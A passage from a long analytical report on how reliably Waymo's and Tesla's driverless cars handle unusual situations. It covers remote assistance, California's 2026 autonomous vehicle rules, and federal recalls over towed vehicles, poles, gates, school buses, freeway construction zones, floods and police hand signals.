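Markey's office argues that cars which often need human guidance are less autonomous than their makers claim. It also notes that several companies program their cars to stop if they lose contact with remote staff, and takes this as a sign that the cars depend on those staff. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, told the *New York Times* that remote help "may be more critical to safe operation than we know".

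The companies reply that their cars do all of the driving and that advice from remote helpers is one more safeguard. Similarly, when a truck driver calls a dispatcher about a closed road, people don't conclude that the driver is unable to drive.

What a car does when no remote helper responds matters more here than how often it requests help. Remote help is a convenience if the car can continue safely or find a sensible place to wait without it, but if the car stops in the middle of an intersection, the helper was doing part of the driving task. Smith similarly argues that a car that waits for help in a live lane, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4.

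By this standard, Waymo's cars were autonomous at most of the dark signals they crossed on 20 December and dependent on human help at the rest. The bounded view fits that evening well, since the service worked only as long as its human backup did. The remedy gives some support to the delay view, because Waymo removed a reason for its cars to request help instead of hiring people to answer. Motional similarly reports that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of its remote sessions in 2022 to about 6 per cent now, though this doesn't show that the total number of sessions has fallen.

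### California's new rules

The California DMV adopted new regulations for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. They let local emergency officials declare an area off limits to driverless cars, after which a company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

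The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, which a car stuck at an intersection may not be able to follow. On 20 December, San Francisco sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 pm asking companies to avoid the area of the fire. A Waymo was still blocking the street at 5:43.

Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, far less than the 53-minute wait during the blackout. The person who answers must know the car's situation. The limit doesn't apply to requests from the cars themselves, so a car could still wait much longer for advice.

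Remote assistants need training and a valid driving licence, and they must be able to immobilise a car or bring it to a controlled stop. The DMV has confirmed that a foreign licence counts, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo can therefore keep its agents in the Philippines, despite Markey's objections.

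The DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, hours or operating area. Previously, its only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit, so Cruise's fleet cut in 2023 had to be voluntary.

Companies must also report when a car becomes immobilised in a traffic lane, for how long, and whether several of their cars were stuck at once. An immobilisation counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. The CPUC already collects data on all stops of two minutes or more in which a car needs outside help, but companies claim that these reports are confidential, and San Francisco cannot see the details. Under the DMV's definition, Waymo would have had to report at most about 63 of its 1,593 long stops during the blackout, because the car eventually drove on in all the others.

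## Which software fixes held: towed trucks, poles, gates and school buses

Federal recalls are the best public evidence of whether a robotaxi company's repairs last. In each filing, the company must describe the fault, the cars affected and the remedy, with dates. The same fleet then keeps driving with the new software, so outsiders can watch for the old failure. Waymo filed three recalls between February 2024 and May 2025 after its cars hit unusual objects. Of those failures, only the collisions with gates are known to have recurred. In December 2025 it filed a recall over cars that drove past stopped school buses. Most of the incidents regulators counted in that case happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix.

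### A towed pickup, a pole and some gates

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a shared turn lane in the middle of the road, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), one of its cars came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither car had a rider, and neither collision injured anyone.

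The system had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. A towed vehicle usually follows the one in front, but this one's rearmost wheels were turned sharply to one side, so it stayed at an angle to the tow truck. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January. It called such an encounter "exceptionally rare" and filed the recall in February 2024, after five discussions with NHTSA. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) presents the filing as a way to inform the public, since every car already had the fix. None of Waymo's later recalls concerns towed vehicles.

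The second collision shows a drawback of running the same software in every car. Two human drivers might have reacted differently to such an odd sight, but both Waymos made the same mistake within minutes. The shared software also allowed one correction to reach the whole fleet, which took just over three weeks.

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide for this to happen:

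- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm a collision with it would do.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole made the car steer clear.

Cruise's car had also relied on a faulty map and a wrong estimate when it pulled over with a woman underneath it. Waymo added the missing road edges near poles to its map and improved its software's response to poles and similar permanent objects. All 672 affected vehicles had both changes by 6 June, 16 days after the crash. If the mapping staff had missed a pole, the new software might still prevent a collision with it.

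Fixing the gate collisions took much longer. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after reports of collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. It asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates or chains since December 2022, and Waymo told the agency about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None of the 16 caused an injury. Waymo said the possible causes were how the system detected the barriers and how it responded to them. The company updated the software in stages and had the final version on its whole fleet by 26 December 2024. It did not recall the older software, which had run on 1,212 vehicles, until May 2025. Waymo claimed only that the update had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

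NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, citing the pole and gate recalls, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* says the agency had found 367 reports, including 109 that involved crashes and one that involved an injury. The investigation also covered cars that had trouble when they entered construction zones, a problem that returned on freeways in 2026.

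Waymo cars also soon had collisions with gates again. The month NHTSA closed its file, a Waymo in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at the entrance to a car park, then moved forward and touched it, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11467*, a tracking website's copy of a federal crash report. In June 2026, a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, was slowing behind an SUV that had stopped at a closed set of arms. The arms lifted, the SUV drove on, and the Waymo then had a collision involving the arms, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15671*. The website lists a speed of 2 mph and no reported injuries for both collisions. The causes may differ from the one Waymo had fixed, but the recall covered "gate-like roadway barriers", which include barrier arms.

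| Object | Vehicles recalled | Collisions in the filing | Fix complete | Known repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | 444 | 2 | 12 January 2024 | None |
| Utility pole | 672 | 1 | 6 June 2024 | None |
| Gates and chains | 1,212 | 16 | 26 December 2024 | At least 2, with barrier arms |

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American school buses carry flashing red lights and a stop sign on a folding arm. In Texas, drivers approaching a stopped bus with these signals on must stop and stay stopped. NHTSA attributes 61 deaths between 2000 and 2023 to vehicles that passed school buses illegally, according to The Verge Today (2026). Almost half of the dead were pedestrians under 18.

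On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and began an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo said it had already made improvements and would add more in its next software release (Insurance Journal, 2025).

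In the recall report it later filed with NHTSA, Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. Waymo's cars have features to keep them from blocking public buses, school buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. The car had detected the bus, but it wrongly put the rule against blocking the bus ahead of the rule to stay stopped for it.

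Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and on 30 October the company decided to fix it without waiting for the next regular release. Between 5 and 17 November it updated the cars so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over keeping out of its way.

Austin's school district, Austin ISD, had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. On 20 November, the district reported 19 illegal passes by Waymos since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. In one of those five, the Waymo passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

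Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, but a pass on 1 December came two weeks after Waymo had finished it. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for almost a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reported that Austin had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road for four hours every morning and four every evening until it had fixed the problem. A pause would have immediately ended most encounters with school buses, but it would also have cost Waymo much of its weekday business in the city. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo had agreed to this and whether it planned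 a recall. Waymo announced the recall in early December but refused to suspend the service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of no collisions.

The August release may not have been the only cause. In its filing, Waymo links 12 citations to the release, all between 25 September and 14 November. But Atlanta's schools had recorded nine illegal passes since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). If any of those happened before the release reached the cars, they were caused by another fault, which the November update might not have fixed.

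### A remote helper's wrong answer

The best-documented failure after the recall began at about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, when a school bus in Austin stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way on the same undivided road correctly stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three other vehicles overtook the bus in the lane beside it.

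The Waymo then sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. In all, the Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

The NTSB's preliminary account does not give a probable cause or explain why the assistant got the answer wrong. Still, the facts it gives suggest that human backup does not always make a car safer. Without the assistant's answer, the car might have waited until the arms folded in.

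The case also led Senator Markey's office (2026) to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is more believable when the advice is a suggested path, which a car can check with its own sensors. This Waymo had requested a fact that it apparently could not determine with confidence, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The same problem arises whenever a car needs human help because it cannot reliably judge the situation itself.

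The assistant worked in the United States, so an American licence or a shorter connection delay would not obviously have helped, but a different rule for doubtful cases might have. Wrongly treating a parked bus as an active one briefly delays a passenger, while the opposite mistake can kill a child. Waymo could therefore require a second person to agree before a car passes a bus that may have its signals on, or have the car wait by default. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent five weeks before the incident, had already asked how the car or a remote assistant decides that it may proceed past a stopped school bus.

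### The recall query of November 2026

Another Waymo passed an Austin bus on a special-needs route two days after the East Oltorf Street incident. In February, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that the company was studying each incident and had already added some further fixes to its software. It was also working with the district to collect data on different patterns of bus lights. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reported another pass on 25 March while children were boarding.

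On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a procedure for checking whether a recall's remedy was good enough. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. The agency will also look for the causes of those later incidents.

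Waymo told reporters that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

Without the total, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query, so more incidents could fall after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped sharply. But if the violations stopped in March, nearly all the later ones happened within about four months. In that case, the changes Waymo made over the winter reduced violations much more than the November fix, which had little effect.

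If accurate, Waymo's statement about citations is some evidence that its fix held. The 12 citations in its recall report came over about seven weeks. At that rate, Waymo would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 weeks of term between late March and early November. Luck cannot explain receiving none, although a change in how schools and police issue citations could.

### Why the buses were harder

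A pole doesn't move, so once the system has located one and rated it as worth avoiding, the right response is the same at any hour and from any direction. The towed pickup was moving, but predicting its path better or giving it more room would have been enough. In each case, engineers had to correct one or two estimates.

The right response to a school bus depends on signals that change within seconds. The car has to recognise the bus, detect whether its red lights are flashing or its arm is out, work out whether its own lane has to stop, wait, and recognise when it may go. If a hypothetical system got each of these five steps right 99.5 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it would still mishandle about 2.5 per cent of stopped buses (1 − 0.995⁵). A system that is good at every step can therefore still break the law regularly. Peña's remark about light patterns suggests that recognition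 was part of the problem even after Waymo had corrected the order of its rules.

The record on gates is mixed, perhaps because gates have something in common with both poles and school buses. A chain across a driveway is much like a pole, but a barrier arm rises for one car and may come down before the next. In Los Angeles, the Waymo stopped for the arm, so it had presumably detected it, but then moved forward while the arm was still closed. Many of the cars that passed school buses had also slowed or stopped correctly before setting off too soon.

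Conflicts between rules also make some fixes harder. Waymo could improve how its cars respond to poles without giving up much else, but a car at a school bus also has to avoid blocking traffic, and engineers must decide which aim comes first in every arrangement of vehicles. In its 2026 recall report to NHTSA, Waymo likewise named wrongly ranked hazards as a possible reason its cars had entered freeway construction zones.

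Some of the contrast comes from how people count failures. The recalls over objects are based on collisions. If a Waymo narrowly misses a badly towed truck, probably nobody outside the company will hear of it. The school bus incidents count as failures even though no collision has come to light, and the public knows about them largely because Austin's buses carry cameras. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, suspects that the recorded cases are "the tip of an iceberg", since many other places have no such cameras.

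Waymo's failures with school buses continued from November to March, even though the company had many encounters to learn from, video, a cooperative source of test data and a strong reason to get this right. The episode is better evidence that common situations can also take several attempts to get right than it is for the ceiling view. The repeated failures fit the pattern that view predicts, but the view is about unfamiliar situations, and a school bus is a familiar one with a demanding rule.

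### How long to wait before calling it fixed

A period without failures is stronger evidence that a fix worked if the failure used to happen often. If the old rate was r failures a week and the fix did nothing, the chance of seeing none for t weeks is e^(−rt). This is the same formula as for fatal crashes, with weeks in place of miles.

Austin had been recording 1.5 violations a week. If the November update had changed nothing, there would have been only about a 5 per cent chance (e^(−3)) of two weeks without a violation, so the district could tell very soon whether the update had solved the problem. It would need longer, 20 weeks of term with no violations, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen by at least nine-tenths, to 0.15 a week or less.

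The towed pickup fix is much harder to judge. Waymo had driven a little over 10 million driverless miles when it filed that recall, and its software had mishandled one such truck. By June 2026 it had driven about 260 million more. If trucks like that one appeared every 10 million miles and the fix had done nothing, Waymo should have had about 26 more cases. It has had no known repeat, which looks like strong evidence that the fix worked.

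But that rate depends on a single event, and people are examining the event only because it happened early. Suppose the long tail contains 1,000 kinds of situation that the software mishandles, and that each comes up once in 300 million miles on average. About 33 of them would appear in the first 10 million miles (1,000 × 10 ÷ 300). For each of those, the chance of no repeat in the next 260 million miles is:

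e^(−260/300) ≈ 0.42

About 14 of the 33 would therefore look fixed even if nobody had changed the software. These numbers are also invented, but the effect is real for any failure that has happened only once. The evidence on the pole is weak for the same reason, since the filing lists one collision. The 16 collisions with gates and chains gave a better idea of the old rate, and they were also the ones with known repeats.

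Waymo can test its fix without waiting for another badly towed truck. It can recreate the encounter in simulation or on a closed course, vary the angle and speed, and see whether the car still avoids the pickup. The company says it rigorously tested the fix before installing it. Such tests can give its engineers good reason for confidence, but outsiders can't check them as they can check a crash report.

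A fix that works may later fail because Waymo keeps changing the software around it. The features that kept its cars out of the way of buses had caused no known trouble until the August 2025 release changed the predictions they used. Engineers therefore have to repeat the tests for old failures with every release, including tests for situations that have not come up on the road for years.

The school bus dispute also lacks a count of the stopped buses that the cars encountered. Waymo believed its cars were better than human drivers after the November update. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimated that their record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, and asked how people could now trust "that fixes are really fixes". Violations could fall because the cars had improved or because they had met fewer buses, for instance during the summer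 holidays. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. To tell which fix worked, outsiders would need that number and the confidential count of incidents, both before and after each update.

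## Closed freeway lanes, flooded roads and police hand signals

Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in California in November 2025 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The service eventually covered the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Within a year, Waymo had withdrawn from freeways twice because its cars kept driving into lanes that road crews had closed. It also recalled its fleet over flooded roads and over police hand signals.

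Andrew Hawkins of The Verge, quoted in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026), writes that Waymo's record has reversed the industry's expectation that freeways would be easier than city streets. Companies had assumed this for years because freeways have no jaywalkers and no turns across oncoming traffic.

### April and May 2026: ramps, cones and floodwater

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and entered a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Road crews had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have known about them before any car arrived. Its Field Safety Committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo improved how it tracked and responded to closures, according to the company's filings with NHTSA.

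Also on 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The system detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove on. Waymo restricted its operations that day and decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report because the company had not yet supplied a final remedy. Waymo also halted service in several southern cities that month.

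The seven cars that entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May drove between cones instead of past ramp signs. Elliot Slade, the passenger whose car the highway patrol chased, was in one of them. He told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" near where the lanes merged. On 19 May, Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes.

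### How freeway service resumed

Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all with the company's fifth-generation driving system, because only those could drive on freeways without a human. Waymo started installing new software on 16 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last vehicle had the update.

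Passengers had to wait longer for freeway rides, which Sataua says gradually returned in late July. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July. Waymo may have spent the intervening month running cars without public riders, although its filing does not cover this period.

The case for resuming was that the software now recognised freeway construction zones better, gave them higher priority relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might already be inside one. The update also improved how cars in construction zones responded to emergency vehicles. Waymo improved its tracking of planned roadworks and gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had driven into a closed zone. The filing includes no test results and no failure rate that the new software had to meet before the cars returned.

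### October and November 2026

The cars were soon entering closed lanes again. Waymo's next recall report listed eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, as Rivers reported. The report seems to count each car separately, so the eight probably include three from 5 November, when three Waymos entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

The next day, a Waymo moved onto the shoulder of Interstate 280 in San Francisco to try to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break. In a traffic break, or rolling roadblock, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them, for instance so a crew can clear debris ahead. An officer swerved in front of the Waymo to make it slow down, and a video of the encounter spread widely.

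Also on 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 9 November, three more cars drove into freeway lanes behind construction cones. At the earlier rate of eight cars in 37 days, Waymo would have expected fewer than one in those three days. The update had not solved the problem, but these three cases don't show that it made the problem worse, because a single confusing closure could account for all of them.

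| Date | Place | Waymos that entered | Type of closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Ramp with closure signs |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | Ramp with closure signs |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Lane behind cones |
| 1 October to 6 November | Includes Route 101 near Burlingame | 8 | Closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | – | 3 | Lanes behind cones |

At least 18 of these 24 entries fell on four days, if the eight include the three cars near Burlingame. Cars running the same software tend to misread the same closure in the same way, as two Waymos did with a badly towed pickup in 2023. An operator can prevent some of these repeats by quickly closing that stretch of road to its other cars after the first mistake.

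The California DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar driverless operation on freeways. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said the cars had repeatedly entered active zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present", and called this an imminent hazard to public safety. The DMV also cited the traffic break. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter.

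The order became public on 17 November. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported the same day that Waymo had also stopped driverless freeway trips in the other states, where the DMV has no authority. The company continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Two days later, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. One concerned closed freeway lanes. The company said none of the 11 incidents in October and November had caused a collision or an injury.

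The other recall concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. A car might stop for an officer's gesture but then enter the intersection without permission. The fault affected software older than a 17 September update, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), so Waymo had fixed it two months before filing the recall. Unlike the closed-lane incidents, this problem had involved a collision.

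On 30 November, California's ban and the nationwide withdrawal from freeways were still in place, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy. The DMV has given no timetable for lifting the ban. It first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

### Why these scenes are hard

A detailed map helps a driverless car on most trips, but it can cause errors when a ramp is closed. The map still shows the ramp as open, and only a temporary sign or a few cones indicate otherwise. The system has to give the sign or cones more weight than a map that is nearly always right.

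Closures are also rare enough for false alarms to be a serious problem. Suppose a fleet passes 100,000 stretches of freeway lane, of which 100 are closed. Its detector recognises 99 per cent of the closures and raises a false alarm at 0.5 per cent of the open stretches:

true alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms: 99,900 × 0.005 ≈ 500

About five in six alarms would be false, even though the detector is rarely wrong about any one stretch of road. A car that braked hard at every alarm would brake unnecessarily 500 times, with fast traffic behind it. Engineers can make the system wait for more evidence, but then it will recognise some real closures too late. These numbers are invented, but the trade-off applies to any rare hazard.

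Waiting for more evidence is riskier on a freeway than on a city street. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car at 65 mph needs almost seven times the distance of a car at 25 mph (65² ÷ 25² = 6.76). It must therefore recognise the closure from much further away, when the cones still look small and other vehicles may hide them. Stopping in a live freeway lane to ask a remote assistant is also risky. In October 2025, a Waymo stopped on US 101 and led to a crash between two other vehicles just over two minutes later. Cars have many more chances to slow down and wait in a city, which may partly explain why Waymo's cars do better there.

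Cones are also difficult because they mark a boundary only as a group. A system could detect every cone, correctly calculate that the car fits between two of them, and wrongly steer through the gap. Crews set cones out differently at every site, and wind and passing cars knock some over. A human driver usually recognises what the cones are for even when several are missing.

Floodwater is hard for a driverless car to judge because cameras and lidar can detect the water's surface but can't directly measure its depth. The car should slow down for a large puddle but stop before a flooded underpass, and the two may look much alike from a distance. A car that stopped for every puddle would be useless in heavy rain. In principle, a system could estimate the depth by comparing the edges of the water with the mapped shape of the road, but the estimate would be wrong if the water had washed part of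 the road away. People misjudge floods too, so floodwater is a harder test than a line of cones.

An officer's gestures can override the lights, signs and lane markings. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes driving as social behaviour as well as a matter of rules. Before moving to California, Hogan had never heard of a traffic break, in which a police car swerves across the road with its lights on. The first one was confusing, but Hogan used common sense, slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. Hogan didn't need a rule about traffic breaks, because the officer obviously did not want to be overtaken.

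The car also has to remember a gesture after it ends. An officer who has told a driver to stop may turn away to direct other traffic, and the driver must still wait. The hand-signal fault was in this part of the task. The car stopped but then moved too soon, much as other Waymos had done at school buses. Hogan adds that the person waving cars through a red light may not be a police officer, and that an officer may divert a robotaxi towards a freeway it is not allowed to use.

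### What Waymo has disclosed about the causes

NHTSA's recall form has a space for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank in its flood report, its June report on construction zones and the amended version of the June report, which it filed on 2 July. By then the cars had returned to freeways, although Waymo had said it would keep them off until it had identified and dealt with the root causes. The company may know the causes and have chosen not to publish them.

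In the flood case, the system had detected the danger, so the main error was in deciding how to respond. In the freeway case, Waymo said the software had ranked other hazards too high "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error, and they need different repairs. Waymo's "and/or" leaves open whether the May incidents all had the same cause.

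The planning explanation is plausible. A system designed to avoid merging traffic at high speed may move away from it into the nearest free space, which could be the empty lane behind the cones. If the software ranks avoiding the merging vehicle above staying out of the closed lane, the car will drive between the cones even though it has detected them. Slade's description of lanes merging fits this explanation, but one passenger's impression is weak evidence of what the software did.

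Wilkins quotes the November notice as describing cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so the problem again involves both perception and planning. Unlike the June recall, the notice also covers the sixth-generation system, and Wilkins reports that the incidents involved both generations. If so, the problem isn't limited to the older vehicles and their sensors.

Waymo has been more open about other failures. It traced the school bus failures to a particular software release and listed four conditions behind the collision with a utility pole, so outsiders could at least judge whether the remedy matched the fault. They can't do this for the freeway failures and can only watch for more of them.

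### Narrowing the domain as a remedy

In both the flood recall and the November freeway recall, Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain without improving the software's ability to recognise the hazard. For floods, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. For closed lanes, it stopped all driverless freeway trips.

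This kind of remedy is quick to put in place. Waymo applied the flood limits to every car on the day of the incident, long before engineers could have written and tested a permanent fix. A freeway ban is also easy to verify, because anyone can see whether driverless Waymos are on a freeway, while verifying a better model of cones takes millions of miles of driving.

But the limits have gaps. The flood recall concerned faster roads, while in November cars got into trouble on city streets. On the morning of 18 November, one Waymo blocked traffic at a flooded intersection at Oak and Cole Streets in San Francisco, and another became disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in The Machine Record's registry of AI incidents. But it did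 not stop the service until around 11 a.m., after the streets had flooded.

Waymo acted earlier for the next storm, pausing its whole Bay Area service on 23 November. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie said the pause would continue indefinitely. The pause kept the cars out of the water, but it left people without the service while human drivers could still choose to travel. Seven months after the flood recall, Waymo was still relying heavily on keeping its cars off the road.

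Hand signals are harder to avoid in this way. An officer may start directing traffic at any intersection after a crash or when a signal fails, so Waymo could avoid such encounters only by shutting down the service or learning about each one in advance. Waymo changed the software instead. The change is too recent to judge, and outsiders don't know how often the cars meet an officer directing traffic.

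### A working safety system or a failure to generalise?

The events of 2026 can be read as a safety system working as it should. Waymo recorded the failures and reported them to NHTSA. It restricted its cars on the day of the flood incident in April and the day after seven of them entered closed lanes in May, although it took nine days to begin reviewing the first Phoenix incident. California then used an option in its new rules to remove freeways from the permit while leaving the city service alone. No one was injured in the known closed-lane incidents that autumn. Aviation regulators ground aircraft after a serious fault for much the same reason, and people don't generally take a grounding as evidence that aircraft can't fly.

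This reading fits the spring better than the autumn. After eight incidents in five weeks, Waymo changed its software but kept driving on freeways, and three more cars entered closed lanes before the DMV stepped in. The company had already restricted freeway driving in April and again in May, each time making changes before sending the cars back. If a safety system works well, the cars should be more reliable after each return.

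The lack of collisions is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each entry has the same chance p of causing a collision, the probability of 11 entries without one is (1 − p)¹¹. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 24 per cent, so the autumn's record is compatible with a chance of nearly one in four. The true figure is probably much lower because, as Hogan points out, Waymo's cars are good at avoiding people and objects. But workers behind cones have arranged their site assuming that traffic will stay out, and may be standing where no driver would expect them.

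The other reading is that the software failed to apply what it had learned from one closure to the next. The cars missed ramp signs in Phoenix, drove between cones in the Bay Area, and entered closed lanes again after an update Waymo had designed to prevent this. One car also failed to treat a row of weaving patrol cars as a barrier, although it meant the same thing as a row of cones. A driver who understood why people close roads would have handled all these situations in roughly the same way.

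The second reading describes the software better, and the first describes how Waymo and its regulators limited the harm. Good containment makes an imperfect car safer to use, which is the bounded view's main claim, but it doesn't help the car handle a closure alone. The bounded view also predicted what happened on the freeways, where serious failures appeared after Waymo expanded the operating domain and the company then had to pull back.

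The evidence for a lasting limit is less clear. Waymo has not published its driverless freeway miles or the number of closures its cars passed correctly, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the June update reduced the failure rate. The cars may have handled thousands of closures between July and November. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it difficult to draw firm conclusions. This difficulty applies to the failures as well as the safety record.

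Hogan expects companies to solve such problems one at a time, "recall by recall", as people learn from experience. This is close to the delay view, and the hand-signal fix is at least an attempt to solve one of them. But a person who has learned to stay behind one rolling roadblock does not need to be taught again for each new arrangement of police cars. If Waymo's cars need a separate fix for each one, the company will keep having to choose between restricting where they drive and waiting for the next variation to appear on the road.

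## Tesla's attempt to drive without detailed maps

Waymo's detailed maps still showed the closed ramps in Phoenix as open. Tesla is trying to do without such maps. Its robotaxis rely on cameras, without lidar or radar, and a neural network turns the video into steering, acceleration and braking. They still need an ordinary navigation map to plan a route. If the approach works as Tesla hopes, its cars could drive in a new city or past unfamiliar roadworks without special preparation.

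### Why it might generalise, and why it might not

Tesla trains the network largely on video from customers' cars. Engineers rely on the network to learn the right response to each kind of hazard from many examples of people driving, instead of writing a separate rule for each one.

The company's main advantage is the number of those examples. By October 2025, customers had driven more than six billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver assistance software (Quartz, *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost*). A situation that arises once in ten million miles would have come up about 600 times, compared with about 27 times in Waymo's 271 million driverless miles. Musk argued that month that a software update could make millions of Teslas already on the road self-driving (AlphaStreet).

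Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told investors in a July 2026 call, published by Tesla (2026), that each new city had taken relatively little effort. He expected the company to eventually open whole states at once, and he mocked the "so-called experts" who say that safe driving requires lidar, radar and detailed maps.

Other companies' failures give his argument some support, because a car that depends less on a stored map is less likely to repeat the map's errors. A mislabelled lane edge on Cruise's map contributed to the 2023 dragging, and a missing road edge on Waymo's map contributed to a Waymo car's collision with a utility pole.

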